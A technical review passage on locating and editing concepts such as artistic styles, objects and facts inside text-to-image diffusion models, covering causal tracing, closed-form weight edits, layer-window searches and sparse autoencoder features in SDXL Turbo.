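The U-Net's first self-attention layer is unlikely to store what Van Gogh's paintings look like, although the result for style seems to suggest that it does. The layer runs before any cross-attention, so at the first denoising step it has received nothing from the prompt. If the clean and corrupted runs start from the same noise, its activations at that step are identical in both. They can differ at later steps only because the latents differ, and by then the clean run's latent contains a partly denoised image in Van Gogh's style. Copying the layer's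 activations therefore carries parts of that image into the corrupted run. The knowledge that produced the brushwork may be in any of the layers that processed the latent in earlier steps.

In a further test that fits this reading, Basu and colleagues replaced the whole encoded prompt with noise in every cross-attention layer after the restored one. Restoring a convolutional layer on the down-sampling path still brought the right object back in the examples they show, so the copied activations evidently contained enough information to draw the object without the prompt. However, the layer may have been passing on information that other layers computed.

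The text encoder's single decisive layer is its first self-attention layer. It is the first to process the corrupted vectors, so restoring it gives all 23 later layers a partly repaired input, while restoring a late layer leaves the contributions of all the earlier ones corrupted. It is also the earliest layer at which the position of "Gogh" can receive information from "Van". Either fact could make the layer decisive even if later layers contribute most of the representation of the style.

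### Removing a style with one matrix

Basu and colleagues used the text-encoder result to design an edit that requires no training, which they named Diff-QuickFix. It changes one matrix, the output projection W of the first self-attention layer. To remove Van Gogh, they pair the caption "Van Gogh" with the more general "painting". Let k be the vector that reaches W at the last subject token of "Van Gogh", and let v be what the original matrix W₀ produces for "painting". The new matrix should map k to v while staying close to W₀. For N such pairs, this is a least-squares problem with a penalty:

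```
minimize over W:   Σᵢ ‖W·kᵢ − vᵢ‖²  +  λ·‖W − W₀‖²
```

The expression is quadratic in W, so its minimum is where the derivative is zero:

```
Σᵢ (W·kᵢ − vᵢ)·kᵢᵀ + λ·(W − W₀) = 0

W·(λI + Σᵢ kᵢ·kᵢᵀ) = λW₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ·kᵢᵀ

W = (λW₀ + Σᵢ vᵢ·kᵢᵀ) · (λI + Σᵢ kᵢ·kᵢᵀ)⁻¹
```

The inverse always exists when λ is positive. With a single pair, the formula simplifies, and its effect on any other input x is easy to see:

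```
W·x = W₀·x + (v − W₀·k) · (k·x) / (λ + ‖k‖²)
```

For x = k and a small λ, the result is almost exactly v, so "Van Gogh" now produces the output for "painting". An input at right angles to k is unaffected. Other inputs shift towards "painting" in proportion to their overlap with k, so an edit can damage related concepts. The same formula explains why an edit can miss a paraphrase. Given the prompt "Starry Night painting", which shares no words with "Van Gogh", the edited model still drew the picture in his style. After an edit replaced the Eiffel Tower with the Taj Mahal, a prompt describing the scenery of Paris still produced the tower.

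The edit takes less than a second, about a thousand times faster than the fine-tuning methods that Basu and colleagues compared it with. Removing 50 artists at once lowered the average CLIP score between the pictures and the artists' names from 0.29 to 0.21. For comparison, pictures of one US president scored 0.22 against the name of another before the researchers updated that fact. Removing Van Gogh hardly changed the scores for unrelated concepts such as Monet, R2D2 and cats.

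Lee, Kim and Hwang (2026) later retested the edit in *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection*, using UnlearnCanvas, a benchmark of 60 painting styles and 20 kinds of object. After the edit, a classifier no longer recognized the removed style in 96.4% of the pictures prompted for it, and the model still drew the other styles recognizably in 93.9% of cases. For objects, the removal rate was 94.0%. The edit did worse on nudity, a concept that depends on pose and context as well as on particular words. It reduced the share of pictures with nudity from 24.8% to 7.1% on one set of prompts, but the average CLIP score on ordinary captions also fell, from 0.310 to 0.273. These figures measure what the edited model draws. A later section discusses whether the knowledge is gone from the U-Net, which the edit doesn't change.

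### Editing works in layers that tracing rejected

Basu and colleagues also tried the edit in each of the text encoder's other self-attention layers. It failed every time, and they concluded that finding the causal layer is important for editing. In *ReFACT*, Arad, Orgad and Belinkov (2023) edited the same encoder in the same version of Stable Diffusion and got a different result. They changed the second matrix of an MLP, one layer at a time, to give roles to new people ("the President of the United States" became Joe Biden) or to change how objects look (an apple became an avocado).

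Edits at each of the 11 tested layers, numbered 0 to 10, produced the new subject in 99.6% to 100% of pictures for the edited prompt. A second set of edits, which changed default assumptions such as the colour of roses, succeeded in 91% to 99% of pictures. Layers differed more in how well an edit extended to related prompts and left unrelated ones unchanged. On a score combining these two measures, layer 7 was best for roles and appearances (0.955, against 0.896 for layer 0), and layer 9 was best for default assumptions (0.817 against 0.777). The comparison for roles and appearances used only ten edits, so the ranking of layers is uncertain, but edits clearly worked beyond the start of the encoder.

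The two results are compatible if the failures came from how Basu and colleagues chose the new output. They replaced one layer's output for "Van Gogh" with the same layer's output for "painting". By layer 5, the residual stream already contains what earlier layers computed from "Van Gogh", and the layer's normal output for "painting" doesn't cancel it. Arad and colleagues searched for an output vector that would bring the encoder's final result close to the result for "Joe Biden". That vector can override what is already in the stream. The search makes their method slower, taking up to two minutes per edit. The studies also differ in the component they edited and in most of their tasks, although both included updating the US president.

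Research on language models had already raised the same doubt. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that causal tracing did not help identify the best MLP layer for overwriting a fact. In one variant of the task, tracing results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer alone predicted success far better.

Lee and colleagues chose separately which weights to change and which layer's output should change, two choices that Diff-QuickFix combines. They always trained the first block of the text encoder. When they pushed that block's output for nudity prompts towards random vectors, only 0.75% of pictures contained nudity, but the CLIP score on ordinary captions fell from 0.310 to 0.187. When they instead trained the block to make the encoder's last block produce random vectors for those prompts, the score on a larger set of captions fell only from 0.315 to 0.304. So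 the first block's weights can be good ones to edit, as tracing suggested, but its output is a poor place to define what should disappear. The researchers' explanation is that early layers contain loose parts of many concepts, which later layers combine into a specific meaning.

### Giving some layers a different prompt

The original team repeated the tracing on several models in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) and found that the text-encoder result did not extend to newer ones. Stable Diffusion 2.1 still had a single decisive layer in its text encoder, but SDXL, which combines two CLIP-type encoders, and DeepFloyd, which encodes prompts with T5, did not. Only about 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net could restore an attribute, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strong candidates.

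The researchers therefore left the activations alone and changed the text that selected cross-attention layers receive. Their method, LocoGen, gives a few neighbouring layers a prompt without the style:

```
for each window of m neighbouring cross-attention layers:
    inside the window:   "a painting"
    everywhere else:     "a house in the style of Van Gogh"
    score = CLIP score of the picture against the original prompt

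choose the window with the lowest average score over many prompts
```

For outdated facts, the researchers put the correct answer in the window and chose the window that scored highest against that answer. Considering only neighbouring layers keeps the search small. SDXL has 70 cross-attention layers, so there are 68 windows of three, compared with 54,740 ways to choose any three layers. The researchers increased the window width, m, until the attribute disappeared. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, two layers were enough to remove most of Van Gogh's style, and widening the window further barely lowered the score. The table shows where the selected windows start.

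| Model | Cross-attention layers | Style | Objects | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| OpenJourney | 16 | 8 | 6 | 6 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| SDXL | 70 | 45 | 15 | 45 |

OpenJourney is a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 and has the same positions, which suggests that fine-tuning did not move them. DeepFloyd had no common position for style. Its window started at layer 12 for Van Gogh and layer 16 for Monet.

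LocoGen's finding that cross-attention layers control style is compatible with the 2023 tracing results, in which most of these layers appeared unimportant, because the two experiments test different things. Tracing restores one layer while the rest of the network works from a corrupted prompt, so it identifies layers that are sufficient on their own. LocoGen withholds the style from a few layers while all the others receive it, which shows which layers are necessary. A pair of cross-attention layers can be necessary for Van Gogh's style even if neither can produce it alone.

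Human ratings show that the style often weakened but did not disappear. Five evaluators compared 132 pairs of pictures, one made with the altered prompt and one without, and rated the change from 1 (none) to 5 (complete). Basu and colleagues report a 92.58% success rate, but this counts every rating above 1. Only 37.5% of style ratings were 4 or 5, compared with 62.2% for objects and 86.7% for facts.

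A method called LocoEdit then edits the selected layers permanently by solving the same least-squares problem as before, now for the text matrices W_K and W_V. After the edit, the vector for "Van Gogh" produces roughly the keys and values of "a painting" in those layers. This lowered the CLIP score for style in all four models in the table, most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney. The edit had little effect on unrelated prompts. On 320 captions about everyday objects, the average score fell from 30.04 to 29.99 after a style edit, compared with 29.61 for Diff-QuickFix.

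These results give some support to the idea that localization helps with editing. In the examples Basu and colleagues show, editing only the selected layers worked better for objects and facts than editing all the layers, which sometimes produced the wrong picture. But changing fewer weights might do less damage wherever they are. Separating the two explanations would require a comparison with editing an equally small set of other layers.

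DeepFloyd is a clearer counterexample. LocoGen found layers that controlled Van Gogh's style, yet editing them produced meaningless pictures. The paper attributes this to DeepFloyd's text encoder, T5. In CLIP's text encoder, each token receives information only from itself and the tokens before it, so the last token of "Van Gogh" gathers most of the encoder's information about the name. In T5, tokens exchange information in both directions, so details of the style spread to the rest of the prompt. An edit that redirects one token therefore misses much of the style, even in the layers that control it.

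### Ranking the blocks of diffusion transformers

Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, took the question to PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA, which have 28, 57 and 10 blocks. Instead of trying every window, they ranked the blocks by how much the concept's tokens add to the image. For text token j and image position i, they computed

```
contribution(i, j) = ‖ Σ_h  A_h[i, j] · v_j,h · W_O,h ‖
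```

where A_h is the attention table of head h, v_j,h is the token's value vector, and W_O,h is the head's output matrix. The result is the length of the vector that the word "Gogh", for example, adds at that position. Unlike the attention weight alone, this measure also takes the token's value vector into account.

The researchers averaged the contributions over image positions, seeds and prompts to score each block for the concept. To check the ranking, they gave the K highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a horse-drawn carriage, a painting", and gave the other blocks the prompt with the artist's name. PixArt-α has separate cross-attention layers, so they could swap the text there. FLUX updates its text vectors from block to block, so they ran the model with both prompts and copied the neutral run's text vectors into the selected blocks.

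In PixArt-α, four blocks were enough to make the styles of about 80% of the artists unrecognizable to an automatic measure of style. Picasso's style needed six to eight and Van Gogh's about twelve, more than 40% of the network. When the researchers asked GPT-4o to compare artists grouped by the number of blocks needed, it described those with few blocks as more abstract and those with many as more detailed. This pattern is plausible and matches the pictures the researchers show, but a language model's description of a list of names is weak evidence. In FLUX, two blocks were enough to noticeably lower the CLIP score for copyrighted characters, while animals depended on many more.

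The same kind of concept was concentrated in a few blocks of SANA but spread more widely in PixArt-α. Zarei and colleagues did not test why. One simple explanation is depth, since SANA has only ten blocks and each handles a larger share of the computation. The models also use different text encoders, a small language model in SANA and T5 in PixArt-α, and the DeepFloyd result suggests that the encoder can affect how widely a concept spreads. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models that differ in only one of these ways.

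The ranking is convenient but not optimal. In PixArt-α, it was about 28 times faster than a search over all windows of six neighbouring blocks, but the six highest-ranked blocks lowered the style score by 0.070, compared with 0.081 for the best window. The ranking also doesn't determine how many blocks (K) a concept needs, so a researcher still has to generate pictures with different values of K and compare them.

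To test whether the ranking helps with editing, Zarei and colleagues fine-tuned PixArt-α to forget the 30 artists it imitates best. Training only the five highest-ranked blocks removed the styles about as well as training all 28, preserved other styles better, and used about 30% less memory. Five blocks seem to be enough to edit out Van Gogh's style, even though withholding his name from fewer than about twelve blocks leaves it recognizable. The numbers can differ because trained blocks can actively change the picture, whereas blocks given a neutral prompt only stop contributing the style. As with ReFACT, an edit can succeed by overriding information that other layers supply. The experiment compares five blocks with the whole network, so it doesn't show whether five other blocks would have worked as well.

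### Different answers for FLUX

The layers that researchers identify in FLUX depend heavily on the test they use. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) describes an attempt to use LocoEdit on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. LocoGen's search relies on text vectors that stay the same throughout the network, so the researchers replaced it with a simpler test. They zeroed the keys and values in three consecutive attention layers at a time and measured how far the CLIP score fell over 100 ordinary captions. The most influential layers were 18 to 20 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 and 1 to 3 in FLUX.

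*Beyond the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) instead traces attributes such as curly hair, a facial expression or the season to block 18 of FLUX.1. When the researchers removed that block's update to the image patches, these attributes disappeared from the picture, and later blocks did not restore them. A few patches had extremely large updates, but removing only those updates left the attribute intact, so the size of an update was a poor guide to its importance.

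Both experiments set part of the network to zero, but at different stages. Zeroing the keys and values in the first layers may keep much of the prompt from ever reaching the image. By block 18, the prompt has already affected the earlier blocks, so zeroing that block's update removes the attribute only from what the later blocks receive. The caption test also averages over everything the captions describe, so the layers it finds matter for following prompts in general and may not be the best ones for removing Van Gogh's style.

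In the newer FLUX.2 klein, activation patching shows that the content of the text vectors changes with depth. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) examines the 9-billion-parameter version on editing tasks, in which the model receives a picture and an instruction. The researchers patched the text activations from one layer at a time into a text-to-image run. For the instruction "Add a traffic cone" with a picture of a parking garage, the activations from the eighth double-stream block produced both the cone and the garage, although the instruction doesn't mention a garage. In another task, a capybara was complete by the eighth block and became less clear when the activations came from later blocks.

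A whole block may also be too coarse a unit for a style. Mazur and colleagues split an artistic style in FLUX.1 schnell into several smaller features and used the connections between features to find more localized targets for steering. A later section describes their method.

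## Sparse autoencoder features in SDXL Turbo

A transformer block in SDXL Turbo adds a vector of 1,280 numbers at each image position, and a single vector can affect an object's shape, material and colour at once. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders to split these vectors into parts that a person can name, such as sneakers or a tiger's stripes, and add to a picture separately. Their NeurIPS 2025 paper was the first to use sparse autoencoders to interpret a text-to-image diffusion model.

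### Superposition

The simplest unit to study in a network is the neuron, a single number in an activation. But many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to tell what an active neuron represents. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network represents many more features of its inputs than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of its own neuron. These directions overlap, so the features can interfere with each other.

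*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this trade-off in small networks that store five features in two dimensions. When the features are active most of the time, the network stores the two most important ones at right angles and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stores all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72° apart, so when one feature is fully active, a reading along its neighbour gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of zero. This error is tolerable as long as few features are active together.

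Higher-dimensional spaces have room for many directions that overlap little. According to the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which Surkov and colleagues cite, d dimensions can hold at least exp(dε²/8) unit vectors with no two having a dot product above ε. For d = 1,280 and ε = 0.3, that is about 1.8 million vectors. A neuron is one coordinate of this space, and many of those directions have some component along it. Changing the neuron therefore shifts many features slightly, which would explain why its effects look unrelated.

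### The sparse autoencoder and its training loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the feature directions from a large collection of activations, without labels. Let h be an activation with 1,280 numbers. The encoder turns it into 5,120 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder turns those back into an approximation h′:

```
a  = W_enc·(h − b_pre) + b_act       5,120 numbers
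s  = ReLU(TopK(a))                   keep the k largest, set the others to zero
h′ = W_dec·s + b_pre                 1,280 numbers
```

Each column of W_dec is one feature direction f, so the decoder computes b_pre + s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂ + …, where at most k of the coefficients s are nonzero. With k = 10, the autoencoder reconstructs each activation using at most ten of its 5,120 features.

Makhzani and Frey introduced the TopK rule in 2013, and Surkov and colleagues adopted it from later research on language models. Earlier autoencoders for language models encouraged sparsity with an L1 penalty, a term in the loss proportional to the sum of the feature strengths. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues explain in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that this penalty shrinks every strength towards zero and that researchers have to find a suitable weight for it by trial. TopK sets the number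 of active features directly, and it gave better reconstructions on GPT-2 at the same sparsity.

Surkov and colleagues trained their autoencoders with the loss

```
L = ‖h − h′‖² + α·‖h − h′_aux‖²       α = 1/32
```

The reconstruction loss, ‖h − h′‖², measures how far the approximation is from the original. The auxiliary loss, ‖h − h′_aux‖², revives dead features, which have not been active on any of the last 10 million training examples. A feature that never ranks among the top k has no effect on h′, so the reconstruction loss can't improve it. The autoencoder computes h′_aux from only the 256 dead features with the largest values in a, so the auxiliary loss can train them. Gao and colleagues train the dead features to predict the error left by the active features, h − h′, whereas the formula in the SDXL Turbo paper trains them to predict the activation h itself. Without countermeasures,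 up to 90% of features died in Gao and colleagues' experiments. The SDXL Turbo paper reports no dead features after training.

A good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an infinitely large dictionary could reconstruct everything with k = 1 by assigning directions densely throughout the space, but would reveal no structure. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on synthetic data with known features, three of four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. Evidence that a feature is meaningful therefore has to come from the pictures that activate it and from interventions.

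### Which activations the researchers decomposed

To find influential blocks, Surkov and colleagues switched off the update of one block at a time and looked at how the pictures changed. They chose four of the eleven cross-attention blocks for their autoencoders. Measurements added during peer review support the choice. Over 20 prompts, the average LPIPS distance was 0.512 for down.2.1, 0.345 for mid.0, 0.395 for up.0.0 and 0.521 for up.0.1, and between 0.161 and 0.281 for the other seven. Some of the U-Net's convolutional blocks, which the autoencoders don't cover, had even larger effects, up to 0.851, and the researchers suggest studying those next.

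The team used SDLens, its library for recording and altering SDXL Turbo's activations, to generate images from 1.5 million LAION-COCO captions, with one denoising step per image. It recorded the update that each of the four blocks adds to the residual stream. Each block works on a 16 × 16 grid, so it produced 256 vectors per image, or 384 million across all images.

Each block has its own autoencoder, which encodes the vector at each of the 256 positions separately, using the same weights. A vector can still reflect the rest of the scene, because the block's attention layers have already mixed in information from other positions and from the prompt.

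### What the reconstructions lose

To measure reconstruction quality, the team generated pictures from 100 random captions and replaced one block's update with the autoencoder's approximation. The table gives the share of variance that autoencoders with 5,120 features explained, and the resulting change in the picture for k = 10.

| Block | Variance explained, k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | LPIPS, k = 10 |
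|---|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | 67.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 0.258 |
| mid.0 | 50.8% | 58.8% | 66.5% | 0.163 |
| up.0.0 | 57.2% | 64.2% | 70.6% | 0.162 |
| up.0.1 | 59.5% | 67.1% | 74.2% | 0.145 |

At k = 10, increasing the number of features from 640 to 5,120 also raised the explained variance by 7 to 12 percentage points. The down.2.1 block had the best reconstruction but the largest change in the image, presumably because errors in an early and influential block affect everything after it.

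These changes are considerable compared with the effect of removing a block, although Surkov and colleagues call them minor. Switching off down.2.1 entirely gave an LPIPS of 0.512, and the reconstruction error alone gave about half that. For up.0.1, the reconstruction error gave a little over a quarter of the LPIPS from switching off the block. These ratios are rough because the two tests used different prompts.

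To edit a feature, the researchers add its direction to the original update, which preserves everything the autoencoder failed to capture. If they replaced the update with the autoencoder's reconstruction, they couldn't tell the effect of the edit from the effect of the reconstruction error.

### Adding tiger stripes to a cat

Feature 4977 of up.0.1 is active in pictures of a white tiger in the snow and a mural of a tiger. To test what it does, a researcher generates a picture of a cat, marks the cat's body except for the ears, and runs the model again from the same noise. When the model reaches up.0.1, a hook changes the block's update at grid position (i, j):

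```
ΔD′[i, j] = ΔD[i, j] + A[i, j]·f         A = α·M
```

ΔD is the original update and f is the feature's direction. M is the mask, which is 1 at marked positions and 0 elsewhere. The strength is α, and a negative value subtracts the feature. The later blocks process the altered vectors as usual, and the cat comes out with a tiger's coat. The team also built an app, SAEPaint, in which users paint the mask with a brush.

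This formula is enough for SDXL Turbo. In the SDXL base model, which uses classifier-free guidance, the researchers add A·f in the prompted pass and subtract it in the empty-prompt pass. When they added the tiger feature in both passes, no stripes appeared, even at double strength. Adding it only in the prompted pass produced stripes, but using opposite signs worked best.

An even simpler test uses an empty prompt and switches off all of a block's features except one. The project page, *Unboxing SDXL Turbo*, shows the resulting pictures. Features from down.2.1 produced recognizable subjects, and features from up.0.1 produced textures. These pictures can preview what a feature does.

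### Naming thousands of features automatically

Each block has 5,120 features, too many for the team to inspect by hand, so it had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, caption the features of down.2.1. For each feature, GPT-4o received pictures in which the feature was inactive, a series with increasing activation, and the five pictures with the strongest activation. It also received copies with the inactive regions covered in white. It then described the common element in at most 15 words. The captions include "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses", "Spectator Seating in Sporting Venues", and the vaguer "Concept of containment or organized enclosure". The captions were unsatisfactory for the other three blocks, whose features have subtler effects.

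The researchers measured specificity, or how similar the pictures that activate a feature are, without using the captions. For each feature, they sampled ten pictures from the 5% that activated it most and averaged the CLIP similarity between all pairs. Features of down.2.1 scored 0.76 on average, and those of the other blocks between 0.70 and 0.74. Individual neurons scored 0.65 to 0.67, random pictures 0.57, and pictures from the same prompt 0.89. By this measure, autoencoder features are more consistent than neurons, although the test covers only strong activations.

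The captions fit the pictures reasonably well. CLIP similarity between a feature's caption and its top pictures averaged 0.21, compared with 0.12 for random pictures and 0.25 for a picture generated from the caption. Pictures generated from an empty prompt with the feature switched on scored 0.19 against the same caption. GPT-4o never saw these empty-prompt pictures, so the agreement is good evidence that the features have the effects their captions suggest.

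Sensitivity, conversely, measures whether the feature activates when it should. For each caption, the team looked up the 100 most similar prompts in its dataset and generated pictures from them. The table shows how often the feature was active on more than a given share of the picture.

| Share of the picture | Prompts similar to the caption | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0% | 60% | 6% |
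| More than 10% | 40% | 0.3% |
| More than 30% | 27% | 0.1% |

On average, a feature was inactive in 40% of the pictures where its caption would predict it. SDXL Turbo may have ignored part of the prompt in some of these cases, and in others the caption may have been too broad, a problem that Gao and colleagues describe in language models. In their example, a feature was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but the explanation "stop" still got a high score.

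Judging by the random baseline, many weak activations probably have little to do with the caption, since few captions as narrow as "Intricately designed and ornamental brooches" would fit 6% of all pictures. Large activations are much more reliable because they almost never occurred by chance.

### RIEBench

Surkov and colleagues built the RIEBench benchmark to compare features with other ways of editing activations. The task is to transfer a visual property from one run to another, using the same-noise prompt pairs described earlier. In the pair with the pig and the bunny with big eyes, for example, the pig prompt is the source and the bunny prompt is the target, and the goal is to make the bunny look more like the pig while changing as little else as possible. SDXL Turbo runs for four steps in these tests.

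A segmentation network, Grounded SAM2, first marks the pig in one picture and the bunny in the other. The researchers then average each feature's strength over the denoising steps and over the positions inside each mask. Calling these averages s_src and s_tgt, they give feature ρ the score

```
score(ρ) = s_src(ρ) / Σ s_src  −  s_tgt(ρ) / Σ s_tgt
```

where each sum runs over all features of the block. Suppose a feature for snouts makes up 3% of the total activation on the pig and 0.5% on the bunny. Its score is 0.025, which puts it near the top. A feature for big eyes is about equally active on both animals, so its score is close to zero and it stays out of the edit.

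The researchers rank the features of all four blocks in one list, add the highest-ranked ones and subtract the lowest-ranked ones. Every position in the masked area receives the same vector. For each combination of strength and number of features, they use LPIPS to measure how much the picture differs from the original bunny, and CLIP similarity to measure how well it matches the pig prompt. A good method greatly increases CLIP similarity while keeping the LPIPS distance small.

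The benchmark compares the features with two alternatives. One transfers individual neurons from the blocks' MLP layers, ranked in a similar way. The other, activation steering, needs no autoencoder. It adds the average update inside the source mask to the target run and subtracts the target's own average. The autoencoders in these tests used k = 160, which makes them much less sparse than the k = 10 ones used for the captions.

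| Edit | Example | Pairs | Result | Block selected most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change object | bunny to pig | 36 | neurons best for larger changes | up.0.0 |
| Add object | flowers in a woman's hair | 27 | no clear difference | up.0.0 |
| Delete object | laptop on a lion's table | 43 | no clear difference | up.0.0 |
| Change content | calm to laughing woman | 21 | features and steering beat neurons | up.0.0 |
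| Change pose | dog lying down to jumping | 20 | no method works well | up.0.0 |
| Change colour | black to white raven | 30 | features and steering beat neurons | up.0.1 |
| Change material | young man to robot | 26 | features and steering beat neurons | up.0.1 |
| Change background | woods to city | 46 | no clear difference | up.0.1 |
| Change style | photograph to pixel art | 47 | features and steering beat neurons | up.0.1 |

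Autoencoder features beat neurons in four of the nine types, but did not clearly beat plain steering in any. Steering's success is easy to understand from the decoder formula. If the researchers transfer all the features, the sum of their directions approximates the difference between the two average updates:

```
Σ (s_src(ρ) − s_tgt(ρ))·f_ρ  ≈  average(ΔD_src) − average(ΔD_tgt)
```

The right-hand side equals the steering vector, so with enough features the two edits differ only by the reconstruction error. Steering also performs well in language models. In *AXBENCH* (2025), a benchmark for controlling them, simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders.

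The features are practical for editing because an edit needs few of them. In the pig example, the researchers transferred 40 to 640 features, compared with 12,800 to 204,800 neurons. These were 0.2% to 3% of the features available in the four blocks and 6% to 100% of the neurons. A person can look through 40 features, remove an unwanted one and try again, which isn't possible with a single steering vector. But the benchmark moves many features together, so its scores are weak evidence of whether each feature is a meaningful unit.

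Edits between a jumping dog and a dog lying down failed because the legs are in different places, and adding one constant vector throughout the mask can't move them. Deleted objects often reappeared elsewhere in the picture, probably because the prompt still mentioned them.

### The roles of the four blocks

Surkov and colleagues propose that the down.2.1 block determines the composition, mid.0 adds some abstract information, up.0.0 fills in local detail, and up.0.1 supplies colour, texture and style. Users of SDXL already called down.2.1 and up.0.1 the "composition" and "style" blocks. When the team switched off down.2.1, objects changed in size, orientation and framing. Switching off up.0.1 removed most colours and textures.

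Several measurements support the proposed role of up.0.1. RIEBench selected it more often than any other block for changes of colour, material, background and style. Its empty-prompt pictures had a CLIP similarity of 0.20 to the word "texture", compared with 0.18 for real photographs of textures. The regions that activated its features were also somewhat more uniform in colour than those for other blocks.

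The researchers also tested how local the effects are by changing the strength of already active features. The table shows the average change in pixel colour inside and outside the active region at a strength of −10, on a scale from 0 to 765. A table caption in the paper reverses the two regions, but the text supports the order used here.

| Block | Proposed role | Change inside | Change outside |
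|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | composition | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | abstract information | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | local detail | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | colour, texture, style | 125 | 27 |

A feature in up.0.1 changes the region where it is active almost five times as much as the rest of the picture. A feature in down.2.1 changes the rest of the picture nearly as much as its active region, which would fit with the block controlling the layout of the whole scene.

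However, RIEBench rarely selected features from down.2.1, which surprised the team because these features had strong effects when people applied them by hand. The benchmark's design may explain this. Both runs start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so their compositions are often similar, and features that are equally active in both get a score near zero. The selection count also ignores the size of each feature's effect, so a feature that rearranges a scene counts the same as one that changes a patch of fur.

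In *ESSI*, Baker (2026) used the same autoencoders to look for features that represent a named object, such as a bird or a horse. His method ranks features by a score like RIEBench's, but it compares the object with 19 different objects instead of a closely matched scene. It then keeps the smallest set of features, at most 64, that lets a linear classifier tell the object from its background nearly as well as it can using all 5,120. In preliminary tests, features from down.2.1 worked better than those from the other blocks, which further supports the importance of down.2.1.

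Baker then removed 20 kinds of object, one at a time, from pictures SDXL Turbo generated in one step. After an edit at down.2.1, a classifier no longer recognized the removed object in 67.6% of the pictures that should have shown it, and still recognized 99.0% of the other objects. When he chose the edit's strength by generating trial pictures, the removal rate rose to 82.7%. SAeUron, a selection method that needs more computation, reached 93.7% with the same autoencoder, so the features can support more thorough removal than the less intensive search achieves.

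The same features could also insert objects into pictures of something else. In the best setting, the classifier's score for the inserted object changed 2.6 times as much as its average score for the other objects. The edit therefore mainly affected the intended object, but the ratio uses absolute changes, so it doesn't show that the object always appeared. Baker used a single seed throughout.

"Composition" may still be too narrow a label for down.2.1. Surkov and colleagues describe it in their conference slides as the block for changing style or adding objects. This description fits features such as 4998, which is active in cartoons, and the many captions that name ordinary objects.

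The role of mid.0 remains unclear. Switching the block off has a visible effect that the researchers found hard to describe, its features changed images the least, and RIEBench rarely selected them. The autoencoder also reconstructed mid.0 least accurately, so it may have missed part of what the block does. Alternatively, the block may contribute information that becomes visible only in combination with other blocks. The researchers acknowledge that studying blocks separately can miss features that depend on several of them.

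### From one step to many

The autoencoders' training data came only from one-step generation, in which the network turns pure noise into a picture in a single pass. In a run with several steps, the later passes start from a partly formed picture, which the training data didn't include. In a test on 100 generated pictures, the explained variance still stayed high through all four steps of SDXL Turbo and all 20 steps of the SDXL base model. The base model has different weights, but SDXL Turbo was distilled from it, so the two probably share many internal directions.

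Edits also carried over to the base model, where Surkov and colleagues added features for tiger stripes, beards and a cartoon look during different parts of a 25-step run. Adding a feature from the first step onward changed the picture heavily, while starting later preserved more of the original. Features from up.0.1 became effective later in the run than those from down.2.1. Earlier research on multi-step models had found that layout forms before material and style. SDXL Turbo seems to follow a similar order within a single pass, from down.2.1 to up.0.1.

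The active features also changed little from one step to the next after the first few steps. This makes a one-step dictionary practical, since a researcher can find a feature in a fast model and try it in a slower one. The team expects the autoencoders to work on most of the roughly 8,700 published adaptations of SDXL, but tested them only on SDXL Turbo and the base model.

High explained variance doesn't rule out features that appear only in the middle of a long denoising run. An autoencoder trained on one-step activations had no examples of these features to learn from, and may approximate them with a mixture of the features it already has. Researchers have since trained dictionaries on activations from many steps, which can reveal these features directly.

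## How features change across denoising steps

A 50-step run of Stable Diffusion sends the latent through the same network 50 times, so each layer produces a sequence of 50 vectors at every image position, called an activation trajectory. The first vectors come from pure noise and the last from a nearly finished picture, but much of the sequence in between is repetitive. In *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models*, Yeung, Poduval and colleagues (2026) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.5, copying an activation accounts for 57% of the variance of the activation ten steps later.

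Researchers have handled the different denoising steps in four ways. Surkov and colleagues trained a dictionary of features on one step and reused it at all the others. Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025), in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, trained a separate dictionary for each step they studied. Separate dictionaries number their features independently, so feature 300 at the first step does not correspond to feature 300 at the last. Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *TIDE*, trained one dictionary on many steps and gave the encoder the timestep as an extra input. Yeung and colleagues trained on whole trajectories, so each of their features is a sequence of directions, one for each timestep.

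### A separate dictionary for each step

Tinaz and colleagues recorded activations in Stable Diffusion 1.4's bottleneck and the nearest block on either side, at the beginning, middle and end of 50-step runs. They used 200,000 prompts to train a separate autoencoder with 5,120 features for each combination of step, block and guidance pass.

The researchers named the features using image segmentation instead of captions from a language model. They generated images from 40,000 new prompts and used existing vision networks to list, locate and outline the objects in each one. They gave a feature an object's name if the region where the feature was active overlapped the object's outline with an IoU above 0.5. If a feature had several names, they averaged the names' word vectors to represent its meaning.

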